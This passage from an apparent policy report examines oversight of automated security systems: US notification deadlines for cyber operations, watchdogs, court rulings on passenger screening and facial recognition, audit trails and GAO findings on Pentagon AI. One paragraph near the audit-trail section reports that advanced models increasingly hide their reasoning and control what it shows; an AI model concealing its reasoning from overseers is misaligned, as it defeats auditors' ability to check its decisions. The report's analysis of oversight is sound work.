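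The comparison's scores are less reliable than its reading of the statutes. Malik and colleagues did the coding themselves, and no independent human coder repeated it. Instead, they gave the task to three separate sessions of a large language model that had not seen their paper. The sessions agreed with one another on 30 of 36 scores but matched the researchers' scores exactly only 53 per cent of the time, mostly because they answered "partial" where the researchers had answered "yes". All three sessions agreed that only the American committees clearly qualify, which is some reassurance. However, sessions of one model can share a misreading, and agreement was poor on whether each body can compel evidence.

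Scoring one body per country also leaves out other forums. The German armed forces generally need the Bundestag's consent before an armed deployment abroad, which is a much stronger power than receiving a notice. It is doubtful, however, how far that rule covers a cyber operation run from within Germany. In the United States, the committees that oversee the military receive their own notices.

### How soon Congress hears about an operation

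American law sets different deadlines for different secret operations. The defence committees are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers.

| Operation | When Congress hears | Who hears |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action, including by cyber tools | As soon as possible after approval and before the action starts | Intelligence committees |
| Sensitive military operation | Within 48 hours afterwards | Defence committees |
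| Sensitive military cyber operation | Within 48 hours afterwards | Defence committees |
| Use of an approved cyber weapon | Within 48 hours afterwards | Defence committees |
| Other offensive and significant defensive military cyber operations | At a quarterly briefing | Defence committees |

The rules on covert action also apply when an agency uses cyber tools covertly, as the Congressional Research Service (2019) notes. These rules have exceptions for emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* explains that in extraordinary circumstances the president may at first limit access to the finding to eight people, who are the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. If there is no time to prepare a written finding, the president must produce one within 48 hours of the decision, according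 to PolicyRisk's *Presidential Approval and Reporting of Covert Actions*.

Under the U.S. Code, the defense secretary must report sensitive military operations to Congress in writing within two days. An operation counts as sensitive if it aims to kill or capture specific individuals, if the armed forces act in self-defence or in defence of foreign partners, or if they try to free someone from hostile forces. Malik and colleagues contrast this with cyber operations, which they say Congress hears about only in a single quarterly briefing on all of them. If so, a committee could wait months to learn of a cyberattack on a power grid.

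They overlook two provisions that greatly weaken the contrast. Since 2017, the U.S. Code has required written notice within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. The rule covers offensive and defensive operations against terrorist groups, and against countries that the United States is not fighting or not openly fighting. It applies only if the operation also carries a medium or high risk of side effects, political retaliation or unintended detection, or meets one of a few similar conditions. A neighbouring section requires notice within 48 hours of any use of a cyber weapon that a military department has approved under international law. It also requires the secretary to report the results of these legal reviews every quarter.

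The quarterly briefing is therefore the main source only for operations that fall outside both rules. There could still be many of these, because the military itself estimates the risks and decides what counts as a weapon. Ali (2019) argued in *The Bloody Nose* that the notice rule would not change the oversight of some cyber operations that prepare the ground for a physical attack. Congress has since rewritten the definition, so this criticism may be partly out of date. None of the definitions mentions autonomy, so a tool that picks its own targets triggers the same notice as one an operator guides by hand.

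Oversight of a cyber operation can depend more on which organisation runs it than on what the software does. The U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* treats clandestine military cyber operations as "traditional military activity", which exempts them from the covert action rules. If an intelligence agency covertly releases software into a foreign network, the president must sign a finding and the intelligence committees are told beforehand. If the military's Cyber Command releases the same software, no finding is needed and the defence committees are told afterwards.

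Suppose officials authorise an autonomous tool on 1 March, release it on 5 March, and let it attack a foreign group's servers whenever it finds them until 30 April. If this is a covert action, they would have to notify the intelligence committees before 5 March. If it is a sensitive military cyber operation, they would have to notify the defence committees within 48 hours "following such operation". If each attack counts as an operation, the committees would hear of the first one within 48 hours of it. If the whole deployment counts as a single operation, the deadline is 2 May. Congress probably had shorter missions in mind, and it could remove the doubt by requiring notice within 48 hours of the tool's release.

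### The proposal for notice within 72 hours

Malik and colleagues would start the notification period even earlier, when officials authorise the deployment. Their proposal covers systems that can begin offensive cyber operations without a person approving each one, if the operations might affect civilian infrastructure. Within 72 hours, the government would have to notify a legislative committee whose members may see secrets. In the example above, the committee would hear about the tool by 4 March, the day before its release.

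The notice would confirm that the government has established internally who is deploying the system and who is in command, and that somebody has assessed whether the expected harm is proportionate. It would also describe the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects, but not the underlying secret evidence. The minister could postpone the committee's full review, but only until the operation ended, and would have to give reasons. The committee would later publish a redacted finding. It would have no legal force, so any consequences would have to come from publicity, the budget or a minister's embarrassment.

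A government could send a notice that looks complete but describes a review that hardly took place. To prevent this, the committee would hold closed sessions to question the people who carried out the review. Malik and colleagues argue that a false document is easy to write, but that several witnesses would struggle to keep up a false story under repeated questioning. They call this a police patrol set off by an alarm, because a dated notice shows the committee where to look. They know of no direct test of the idea in secret oversight, and they acknowledge that legislators may still neglect the work.

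British experience gives reason to doubt the procedure. Malik and colleagues say they borrowed it from the Intelligence and Security Committee, which, in Gaskarth's account, could not question the lower ranks. A committee using this procedure would need an explicit statutory right to question the engineers and lawyers by name or position.

One of the three objections they answer is that governments will resist any new duty to disclose military secrets. They reply that the notice contains conclusions and not evidence, and that committees already handle such material in private. This is only partly convincing, because a list of planned targets is among the most sensitive secrets a government has, even without the evidence behind it. A better reply is that the American intelligence committees already hear of covert actions before they start.

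Another objection is that the duty might discourage governments from using AI to defend their networks. The proposal therefore exempts purely defensive tools, which would include the agent that cut off the hospital. But some systems both defend and attack. Deeks describes a winning entry in a 2016 US government competition that could repair friendly systems while attacking weaknesses in an adversary's. She also cites reports that the National Security Agency developed, or at least wanted, a program to detect attacks and retaliate automatically. An agency could label such a program defensive and never report it. The exemption should depend on whether the tool can affect anyone else's network. The hospital case suggests that a domestic disconnection also needs a forum, even if that forum is a civilian regulator.

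Malik and colleagues consider the last objection the most serious. If the duty began only once a government had formally established who was in command, the government could avoid it by never doing so. They would therefore attach the duty to the authorisation. Officials might still give a vague, standing authorisation for a whole class of operations, as British ministers can for operations abroad, and notify the committee once. To prevent this, the law would need to set an expiry date for authorisations and require a new notice when the targets change.

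Their three historical cases add little support. They state that no congressional committee received a briefing before the United States and Israel used Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. This is hard to establish, because a secret briefing to a few leaders might have left no public trace. The other two cases are Russian and Chinese operations, and a rule that depends on an independent legislature would have changed nothing in either country.

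### Specialist watchdogs

Expert watchdogs can often examine operations that parliamentary committees are not allowed to review. Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, for example, can review particular operations, which the country's parliamentary committee cannot do. These watchdogs have full-time staff who do not need to win elections, and they can carry out the routine checks that legislators avoid. However, they mostly deal with intelligence and surveillance, and few have any say over military targeting.

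Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) may review the two main intelligence agencies and the security work of any other federal department. It can see almost everything except cabinet secrets. NSIRA examined how the border agency selects air passengers for closer checks, partly by using automated rules that compare their data with risk scenarios. It found that the agency could not always justify the indicators it used, which created a risk of discrimination. NSIRA has also begun a review of how security agencies use and govern AI. Its recommendations are not binding, and a minister who rejects them risks only criticism.

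In 2022 the Dutch review committee, the CTIVD, reported on automated tools that search open sources for the intelligence services, and warned that the law provided too few safeguards for tools that reach so much personal data. Since July 2024, a temporary act has let the CTIVD order the services to stop certain cyber operations while they are under way, though the minister can appeal to the country's highest administrative court. The act shows that a democracy can let an outsider intervene in a live operation, which most of the statutes in the six-country comparison bar parliamentarians from doing.

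Senior judges at Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) must approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants before they take effect, and inspectors later check how agencies used them. But a judge who approves the collection of data does not necessarily approve the software that later ranks the people in it. In 2025, IPCO's technology advisers published a guide to help agencies judge whether using AI in an investigation is proportionate. Inspectors can draw useful questions from the guide, but it is not evidence of how any agency uses AI.

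The American equivalent is currently the weakest. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can read secret files on counter-terrorism programmes and give advice, and Patel notes that it has reported on facial recognition at airports. In January 2025 the White House removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving one member, two short of the quorum needed to open new investigations. Deeks suggests a similar expert board for AI. Patel agrees that such oversight is critical but says the existing board would need a much wider mission and far more resources. A new board would also need protection against dismissals, since a president could otherwise disable it without changing its legal powers.

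Patel also looks inside the agencies, where chief AI officers have to both promote AI and check its safety. She wants Congress to set minimum staffing for privacy offices and let their staff answer directly to the committees. She also suggests that agencies publish summaries of their yearly inventories of high-impact AI. The 2024 rules that required these inventories are no longer in force, so Congress would now have to require them itself.

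### The defence act for 2027

Congress can write such duties into the defence authorisation act it passes nearly every year. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon before the latest bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee completed its version on 16 June 2026, and Arms Control Today reported that it contained rules on AI and autonomous weapons. A requirement of human judgment would be firmer in statute than it is in Directive 3000.09.

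The House passed its own bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee released a negotiated text based on both bills, but the two chambers had not fully agreed. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that each chamber released a version that day. It was therefore still unclear whether the Senate committee's rules would become law, which requires both chambers to pass the same text and the president to sign it.

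The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons used against small drones. It also incorporates the yearly intelligence authorisation act, so one bill could amend the reporting rules for both the military and the intelligence agencies. Congress could use it to start the 48-hour notice period when an autonomous tool is released, and to require notices to state whether a person approved each attack. Without that information, the defence committees could not tell from a notice whether a rule on human judgment made any difference.

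## What courts have said about automated security decisions

Notifying a committee does not help a traveller whom border officers have wrongly taken aside. A court may help, because judges can order an agency to change a system or stop using it. In most of the leading cases, judges have relied on general rights to privacy and fair procedure rather than special rules for AI, so the security exemption in the EU's AI Act does not by itself protect an agency from being sued. Most of the cases concern systems that support human decisions rather than systems that decide autonomously.

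### Air passengers and criteria that change themselves

A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send the booking data of everyone who flies into or out of the Union to a national passenger information unit. The unit's software compares each record with databases of wanted people. It can also test the record against criteria that officials set in advance, such as a pattern of bookings typical of drug couriers. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the EU Court of Justice (CJEU).

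The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) described the scheme as "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance but upheld the directive by reading it narrowly. Only fighting terrorism and serious crime can justify such surveillance, and the offence must have at least an indirect link with air travel. Units may compare passengers only with databases of people and objects that the authorities are seeking or have under alert, not with everything the intelligence agencies hold.

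Because the directive refers to "pre-determined" criteria, the court concluded that units may not use machine learning that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It also reasoned that people might be unable to understand why such a program had matched a passenger. An official could not then check the match properly, and the passenger could not effectively challenge it in court.

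This still permits some machine learning. A model that engineers train on past cases, freeze and submit for approval doesn't change its own criteria, though it could still fail on the second ground if nobody can explain its matches. The agent in the hypothetical hospital case, which retrained every week without anyone reviewing the result, would fail on both grounds if a similar rule applied to cyber-security.

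An official at the unit must review every match individually before passing it on, and must drop it if nothing supports a reasonable suspicion or if there is reason to believe that the software's results are discriminatory. The unit needs clear, objective criteria for this review and must keep records of both the automated and the human step. Police or border officers who receive a match may not base a decision that significantly affects the passenger on the software's result alone, and must follow the reviewer if the reviewer disagreed with the software. The software's matching criteria must count circumstances in a passenger's favour as well as against, and must not put an ethnic or religious group at a particular disadvantage, even if they are neutrally worded.

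Passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to sue, but the authorities need not reveal the criteria at that stage. If a passenger does sue, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program operates. The passenger must see them too, unless this would threaten state security. An agency could not meet these requirements if its supplier refused to disclose how the product works.

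### Why most of the people flagged are innocent

The judges knew that most of the software's matches were wrong. According to figures they took from the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), human reviewers rejected the matches for at least five out of six people the software identified in 2018 and 2019. Even very accurate software can produce a higher share of false matches than this if it is looking for something rare.

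Suppose that a million people fly and that 100 of them are serious criminals. The software flags 99 per cent of the criminals and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else:

- criminals flagged: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- innocent people flagged: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Only 99 of the 10,098 people flagged, or about 1 per cent, are criminals. More generally, if *p* is the proportion of passengers who are criminals, *s* the proportion of criminals whom the software flags and *f* the proportion of innocent people whom it flags, then

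proportion of flagged people who are criminals = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, the result depends mostly on *f*. Catching every criminal instead of 99 per cent would add only one person to the list. For even half of the flagged passengers to be criminals, the software could flag no more than about one in 10,000 innocent passengers.

The European figures show the same effect. The EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, cites Commission statistics for 2019 in which the software flagged 0.59 per cent of passengers and the units passed on 0.11 per cent. For every million passengers, that is 5,900 flagged and 1,100 passed on, so reviewers rejected about 4,800 matches, or 81 per cent, which is close to the court's five in six. Those 4,800 people were less than half a per cent of all passengers. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise that its software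 was right about more than 99 per cent of innocent travellers, even though most of its matches were wrong.

The real system appears to do better than the imaginary one, but the two define a correct match differently. The example counts only criminals, while the European figures count anyone whose match survived review. Some of these people will have done nothing wrong, and their match may have survived because they really were the person named in an alert. The result also depends on where the counting starts. *Passenger data at German police* (2021) reports 111,588 "technical" matches in Germany in 2019, of which only 1,960, under 2 per cent, remained after checking. Many of the others arose because names were spelled similarly and the airline data often lacked a date of birth.

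The digital rights network EDRi argues in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022) that such an error rate shows the screening is unsuitable for its purpose. The court accepted that the errors limited its suitability, but noted that the screening had already identified some passengers who posed a risk. For this, the court relied on the Commission, which had proposed the directive. The EDPB was less convinced, and wanted the small number of successes weighed against the large amount of data that the units process.

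The court considered that the scheme's suitability depended essentially on the human check that follows. The example partly supports this. If reviewers cleared 99 per cent of the innocent people and kept all the criminals, about 100 innocent people would remain alongside 99 criminals. But reviewers can do this only if they notice the software's mistakes, and whether they do has to be tested by experiment rather than decided by judges.

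### Police files in Germany, benefit fraud in the Netherlands

The German states of Hesse and Hamburg passed laws that let police link separate databases and search them together, according to JURIST's *German constitutional court declares police use of automated data analysis unconstitutional* (2023). Hesse's police used software from the American company Palantir. The Society for Civil Rights, a campaign group known by its German initials GFF, supported a challenge, and in February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled both laws unconstitutional.

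In *Automated data analysis* (2023), the German Federal Constitutional Court held that analysing data the police already hold is a new interference with the rights of everyone whose data are analysed. How serious it is depends partly on how intrusively the police collected the data, so data from a bugged home need more protection than data from a traffic accident. Linking files can also reveal information about a person that no single file contained, so the analysis needs its own justification.

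A legislature that wants to allow far-reaching analysis must therefore restrict it to cases of "identifiable danger", in the words of DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023), and the danger must threaten something as important as life or liberty. If the statute narrows the data and methods enough, the police can act on weaker grounds. In both cases, parliament must write the limits into the law rather than leave the police to set them later in an internal manual. This is stricter than the CJEU's approach to air travel, which permits the screening of every passenger on flights covered by the directive before there is any sign of danger.

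Hamburg's provision became void at once, while Hesse had until 30 September 2023 to amend its law, according to International IDEA's *Police use of surveillance software ruled unconstitutional* (2023). Hesse did so, but GFF maintains that the new laws in Hesse, Bavaria and elsewhere still fall short, and has lodged further complaints. The Bavarian complaint concerns a search platform built on Palantir's Gotham software, as heise online's *Constitutional complaint against Palantir deployment in Bavaria* reports. The case on Hesse's revised law was still open in March 2026, when the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, sent the court an expert opinion. *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026) discusses whether anyone can audit the software and how far the police depend on its supplier.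 The 2023 test is settled law, but whether the newer statutes pass it is still disputed.

The Dutch case on Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) is a useful comparison. The government used SyRI to combine data from several public bodies and find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The Hague District Court found in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The government had refused to publish the risk model or its indicators, arguing that fraudsters would adapt. It also gave the judges too little information to check its account of the system, and the law did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had flagged them.

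Security bodies make the same argument about adversaries, often with better reason. But the Dutch government lost largely because the judges could not verify how the system worked. The CJEU allowed authorities to keep their criteria from passengers as long as a court can see them. The two rulings suggest that an agency can defend secret detection rules if it lets judges examine them.

### Facial recognition in Cardiff and London

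With live facial recognition, cameras scan the faces of passers-by, software compares them with a watchlist, and an officer decides whether to stop anyone it matches. South Wales Police trialled this in Cardiff. Edward Bridges, a resident who was not on any watchlist, sued because he believed the cameras had scanned him on two occasions.

Bridges won his challenge to police use of facial recognition in the Court of Appeal in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). Tomlinson (2020) describes three failings in *Case Law, R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable*. The rules left officers too free to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had not properly assessed the effects on data protection. It had also breached the statutory equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect different groups, because it never established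 whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data. The judges understood the commercial reasons for this but held that they did not excuse the police, who could not hand the duty to a supplier.

The court upheld only part of Bridges's challenge. It found the two uses of the cameras proportionate, so a police force that wrote better rules and tested its software could use the technology lawfully.

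London's Metropolitan Police adopted a more detailed facial recognition policy in September 2024. Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged it, arguing that it still gave officers too much discretion. Thompson had walked past the cameras near London Bridge in February 2024, and the software matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints.

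In April 2026, the High Court rejected a challenge to the police's policy on facial recognition cameras in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The judges held that the policy sufficiently limits why, where and against whom the police may use the cameras. It allows them at crime and missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. A senior officer must authorise each deployment after considering whether it is proportionate, including whether it might deter people from protesting. The judges called this "a far cry" from an individual officer's hunch.

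The limits on live facial recognition are looser than they sound. Page (2026) explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the police divide London into small hexagons and treat those in the top quarter for recorded crime within each local command as hotspots. They also draw on "operational experience", which the claimants considered subjective but the judges accepted as the force's collective, evidence-based knowledge. A quarter of the hexagons covers a large part of London, but that doesn't make the choice arbitrary, which was the legal question.

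Page also lists what the court did not decide. The claimants did not ask whether the cameras were necessary, and they barely raised the equality duty that had helped Bridges win. The police may have used one watchlist at two locations, but the judges did not rule on this because they were reviewing the policy, not how officers applied it. They also declined to consider permanent cameras, calling the question speculative.

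In June, SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported that London police would mount cameras on lampposts and similar structures in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. During a six-month pilot in Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed such cameras and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. Those figures do not include how many people officers stopped by mistake. Thompson has said that he intends to appeal, and the Home Office has consulted on new legislation, so the April ruling may not be final.

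### The No Fly List and secret reasons

Agencies nominate suspects for the American No Fly List, and staff at a screening centre run by the FBI accept or reject them. Software only compares the list with airline bookings, a step that produced mistaken matches between similar names. Lawsuits over the list therefore reveal little about how judges would treat a machine's choice of suspects, but they do show how far an agency can withhold its reasons.

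In *Latif et al v. United States Department of Justice et al* (2014), the US District Court for the District of Oregon ruled that the old procedures violated due process. According to the campaign site Papers, Please! (2014), travellers who had been refused boarding and had sought redress were entitled to know whether they were on the list, to receive at least a summary of the reasons and evidence, and to have some chance to rebut them. Travellers who do not know the allegation against them gain little from an invitation to submit evidence. The judge did not demand that the government open its files.

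The government revised its procedures, and the same plaintiffs challenged the new version. They argued in the ACLU's *Plaintiffs' Renewed and Combined Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2015) that due process required the government to disclose all its reasons and evidence. The government's lawyers countered in the US Department of Justice's *Defendants' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2015) that disclosing information "where possible" was enough. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the new procedures were adequate for the plaintiffs who remained on the list, even though the government had withheld some of its reasons. An agency in that court's region must therefore tell listed Americans that they are on the list and give them what it can safely disclose, but it may withhold the rest.

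Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, travelled to Sudan on business in 2009. He alleges that FBI agents told him there that he was on the No Fly List and offered to help remove him if he became an informant. He sued, and the government later took him off the list and asked the courts to dismiss the case because there was nothing left to decide. It promised not to list him again based on "currently available information".

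In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously refused to dismiss Fikre's lawsuit as moot after the government removed him from the no-fly list. *Supreme Court rules no-fly list dispute can go forward* (Howe, 2024) explains that a defendant who stops the disputed conduct has a "formidable burden" to show that it will not recur. The government's promise did not rule out relisting Fikre for similar conduct in the future. The same rule should make it harder for an agency to escape judgment by deleting a wrong match or changing a threshold once somebody sues. However, The Hill's *Supreme Court unanimously rules against government in No Fly List case* reports that Justice Gorsuch called the ruling "provisional", and the government could still prove later that the dispute was over.

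### Closed hearings and security-cleared advocates

If an agency cannot show a claimant its evidence, a judge can examine it in a hearing closed to the claimant and their lawyer. The Congressional Research Service's *The No Fly List* (2014) describes such a procedure for listed travellers, in which an appeals court reviewed the file in private and heard only from the government.

Britain and Canada use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who read the secret evidence and argue on behalf of the person excluded from the hearing. Britain introduced special advocates in 1997 for deportation cases involving national security, and a 2013 statute extended closed hearings to ordinary civil claims. Once British special advocates have read the secret file, they generally may not discuss the case with the person they represent unless the court permits it.

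The main argument for closed hearings is that the alternatives are often worse. A court that insists on openness may have to exclude the secret evidence, which can force a government to abandon a sound case. Or the court may have to dismiss the claim altogether, as American courts sometimes do to protect state secrets. In a closed hearing, a judge can at least read the audit trail and ask who set a threshold.

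The main objection to closed hearings is that the excluded person may be the only one who knows the innocent explanation. Suppose software flags a man because he flew to the same border town three times in a year. His mother lives there, but the special advocate does not know this and cannot ask him. Judges may also be too easily convinced by evidence that nobody has been able to contradict. The UK Supreme Court gave weight to such concerns in *Al Rawi* (2011), when it refused to allow closed trials of civil claims without a statute. Parliament passed such a statute in 2013.

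As a partial remedy, European judges have settled on giving the person the gist of the case against them. In 2009 Britain's highest court held that people under control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates effectively. The CJEU's ruling on passenger data cites the court's 2013 judgment in *ZZ*, which required the authorities to tell a man the essence of their grounds for refusing him entry to Britain.

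Closed hearings probably suit disputes about software better than disputes about what somebody did. A claimant has no special knowledge of a program's error rate or training data, so the ban on talking to the advocate does less harm in disputes about software. The advocate would need a cleared technical expert, though, since few lawyers can find a fault in a model by reading its documentation. But if the software relied on a fact about the claimant's life, such as the three flights, the claimant needs to hear that fact.

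### Who can sue, and over what

A claimant must know that something has happened and must usually have standing, meaning a personal stake in the dispute. Thompson found out about the false match because officers stopped him, but a person whom software has ranked as worth watching gets no such sign. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that lawyers, journalists and campaigners who feared that the government was intercepting their international calls lacked standing. Because the programme was secret, they could not show that the government was doing so or certainly would.

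Some countries make it easier to bring a claim. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears claims from people who only suspect they were under surveillance, but if it finds nothing unlawful, it does not tell them whether they were watched. In Germany and Belgium, claimants could challenge the statute itself without proving that the software had selected them. *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* examines how the Ligue used this route to bring passenger screening before the CJEU.

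When judges review a statute or policy, they learn what officers may do but much less about what they did. In the London case, the High Court refused to admit expert reports on how widely the police could use the cameras and how effective the cameras were, because neither question affected whether the policy was lawful. The refusal followed settled law, but it means the police cannot cite their victory as evidence that the cameras work.

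Foreigners and people abroad have the least chance of a hearing. In 2010 an American judge dismissed a lawsuit in which the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen in Yemen, tried to stop the government from killing his son. The father knew of the danger only because newspapers had reported it. The judge held that he lacked standing and that the decision belonged to the political branches. Officials had chosen al-Awlaki as a target, but his father would have faced the same obstacles if software had chosen him.

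The number of rulings against a system is a poor measure of how often it makes mistakes, because agencies can settle a strong claim or correct the claimant's record before a judge rules, as the government tried to do with Fikre. Fifteen years after he flew to Sudan, the Supreme Court had decided only that his case could continue.

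## What auditors have found

Unlike judges, who hear only the disputes that people bring, auditors choose what to examine. Some also have security clearance, so they can examine systems that the people affected have never heard of. In a process audit, they check whether an organisation has suitable rules, staff and procedures. In a system audit, they examine or test one piece of software. To audit a single decision, they have to reconstruct what happened.

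After the hypothetical night-time disconnection of a hospital, a process audit would check whether the cyber-security centre was required to test its agent before switching it on. A system audit would measure how often the agent cuts off hospitals that nobody has attacked, and an audit of the decision would examine why it cut off this hospital at 2.40 that morning. The centre could pass any one of these audits and fail the others. For example, it could be well run and still buy a bad model, or its model could be right in nearly every case but wrong about this hospital.

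### What an audit trail has to contain

An auditor needs seven kinds of record to reconstruct an automated decision. In the hospital's case they would be:

| Record | What the centre would store | What the auditor could not establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model after that week's retraining, with its settings | Whether the retraining introduced the fault |
| Inputs | The traffic the agent examined and the threat data it used | Whether the agent had misleading or incomplete information |
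| Threshold | 10 per cent | Whether the estimate was wrong or the rule was too strict |
| Output | An estimate of 30 per cent and a total disconnection | Whether the agent did what its rules required |
| Human action | Who received an alert, what their screen showed and what they did | Whether anyone had a real chance to intervene |
| Time | When the traffic arrived, the agent acted and an officer responded | Whether the alert came early enough to matter |
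| Authority | The legal power, the official who approved the agent and the date that approval expires | Who has to answer for the disconnection |

With these records, an auditor can run the stored model on the stored traffic. If the result is 30 per cent again, the agent worked as designed, and the auditor can examine the threshold and the role of whoever approved it. A different result, such as 4 per cent, means that the record is incomplete or somebody has changed it. The centre has to keep every weekly version of the model so that the auditor can test the one that acted. Some models involve chance, so the auditor may have to run them many times to see how often they reach the same result.

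Besides a name and the word "approved", the entry for human action needs to show what the officer saw and how long they had to decide. Otherwise, a forum cannot tell whether the officer made an informed decision or was a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the actions of a system they had little control over.

No agency can keep everything. A tool that inspects millions of packets a second would soon fill any archive, so the centre might store full inputs only for the cases in which the agent acted, plus a random sample of the rest. The sample matters because nobody complains about an attack that the software missed or an intelligence report that it discarded. Suppose an auditor checks *n* randomly chosen discards and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate is *e*, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when

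*e* ≈ 3/*n*.

If auditors find no errors in a sample of 1,000 discarded items, the error rate is unlikely to be above 0.3 per cent. A service whose software discards a million items a day could still be wrongly discarding 3,000 of them.

The organisation under audit usually writes the audit trail. It can make tampering visible by giving each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code, so that changing one entry invalidates all the codes after it. This works only if somebody outside the organisation regularly receives the latest code, and it cannot reveal an event that nobody logged.

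An agent built on a language model may write out its reasoning before it acts, and an agency might want to store that text as the explanation for the action. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. Both changes make the stored text a weaker record of how the agent reached its decision.

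### GAO's accountability framework

Auditors also need criteria. GAO published a framework for AI in June 2021, after a forum with experts from government, industry and non-profit organisations. The framework contains 31 practices under four principles, with suggested questions to ask and evidence to collect for each practice.

Nine practices concern governance. Managers should set clear goals, assign roles and authority, hire people with the right mix of skills, consult those with a stake in the system and plan for its risks. They should also write technical specifications, comply with the law and give outsiders access to information about the system's design, operation and limitations. A security organisation could at least partly meet this last aim by giving the information to outsiders with security clearance.

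The eight practices on data distinguish the data developers used to build a model from the data it receives in operation. The agency should document where the development data came from and assess whether it is reliable. It should also know which data streams the system depends on in operation and check them for bias, security and privacy. The hospital agent depends on threat data from an outside supplier, so a fault in that data could cause needless disconnections even if the model were sound.

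Under the performance principle, another nine practices require agencies to catalogue a system's components, define measures that others can reproduce, and test the components both separately and together. Agencies should also look for bias and write procedures for human supervision. Testing the whole system matters because two good components can work badly together, as when an accurate detector is connected to a switch that can only cut off everything.

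The last five practices deal with monitoring after deployment. An agency should set a limit in advance on drift, meaning change in the model or its incoming data. It should record what monitoring finds and how staff respond, check periodically that the system is still useful, and set conditions for expanding its use. If AI systems needed signed approval, as covert actions do, a drift limit would help determine which updates need a new signature.

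Participants in GAO's forum wanted outside assessors to receive test results, change logs, records of key design choices and a copy of the model or its code. That would be enough for a thorough audit of the system but not of the hospital's disconnection, because "traceability" in the framework means documenting monitoring results and corrective actions. An agency could do that every month and still not know what its agent received at 2.40 on a particular morning.

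### Ten uses of AI at the Pentagon

In October 2026 GAO reported on how the Department of Defense puts its responsible-AI policy into practice. Officials told the auditors that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, they were still collecting information and thought the true total was probably higher. The public cannot compare the figure with a published list because the department is exempt from the inventory that civilian agencies must compile, as GAO notes in a review of generative AI.

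The auditors surveyed ten components of the department about one use of AI each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, two intelligence agencies and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The uses included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which can carry out multi-step tasks by itself.

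Nine of the ten components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so, and seven had taken steps to establish oversight activities. But EconoTimes reports that, when asked about the selected systems, four components said that no requirement for their system matched the department's responsible-AI tenets, six priorities that the deputy defense secretary set in 2021. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment; the other seven said someone would. Four had not identified operational risks.

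Testers check a finished system against its requirements, which are written statements of what it must do. If none of the requirements reflects the tenets, the system can pass every test without anyone having examined what the tenets cover. It may still be safe, because other rules apply to it, including Directive 3000.09 if it is a weapon. A system may also have a monitor whom the respondent did not know about. But an office that doesn't know whether anyone is monitoring its system could not answer the first question a committee would ask about it.

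Findings from the ten selected cases cannot be generalised to all 378 uses, as GAO itself cautioned. Even in a random sample of ten, finding four without matching requirements would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. The survey also relied on the components' own answers. They gave these between June and August 2025, so the survey cannot show what changed after the department's January 2026 strategy made speed the priority.

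GAO's findings about the central oversight staff are firmer because they do not depend on a sample. The Responsible AI Division, which was supposed to build trust in military AI through testing and monitoring, had ten authorised posts, including one for an AI ethicist, but had filled only three by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest while the department was restructuring it. In April 2026, almost four years into the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 of the plan's 64 tasks (45 per cent) were unfinished, though this count does not distinguish minor tasks from important ones.

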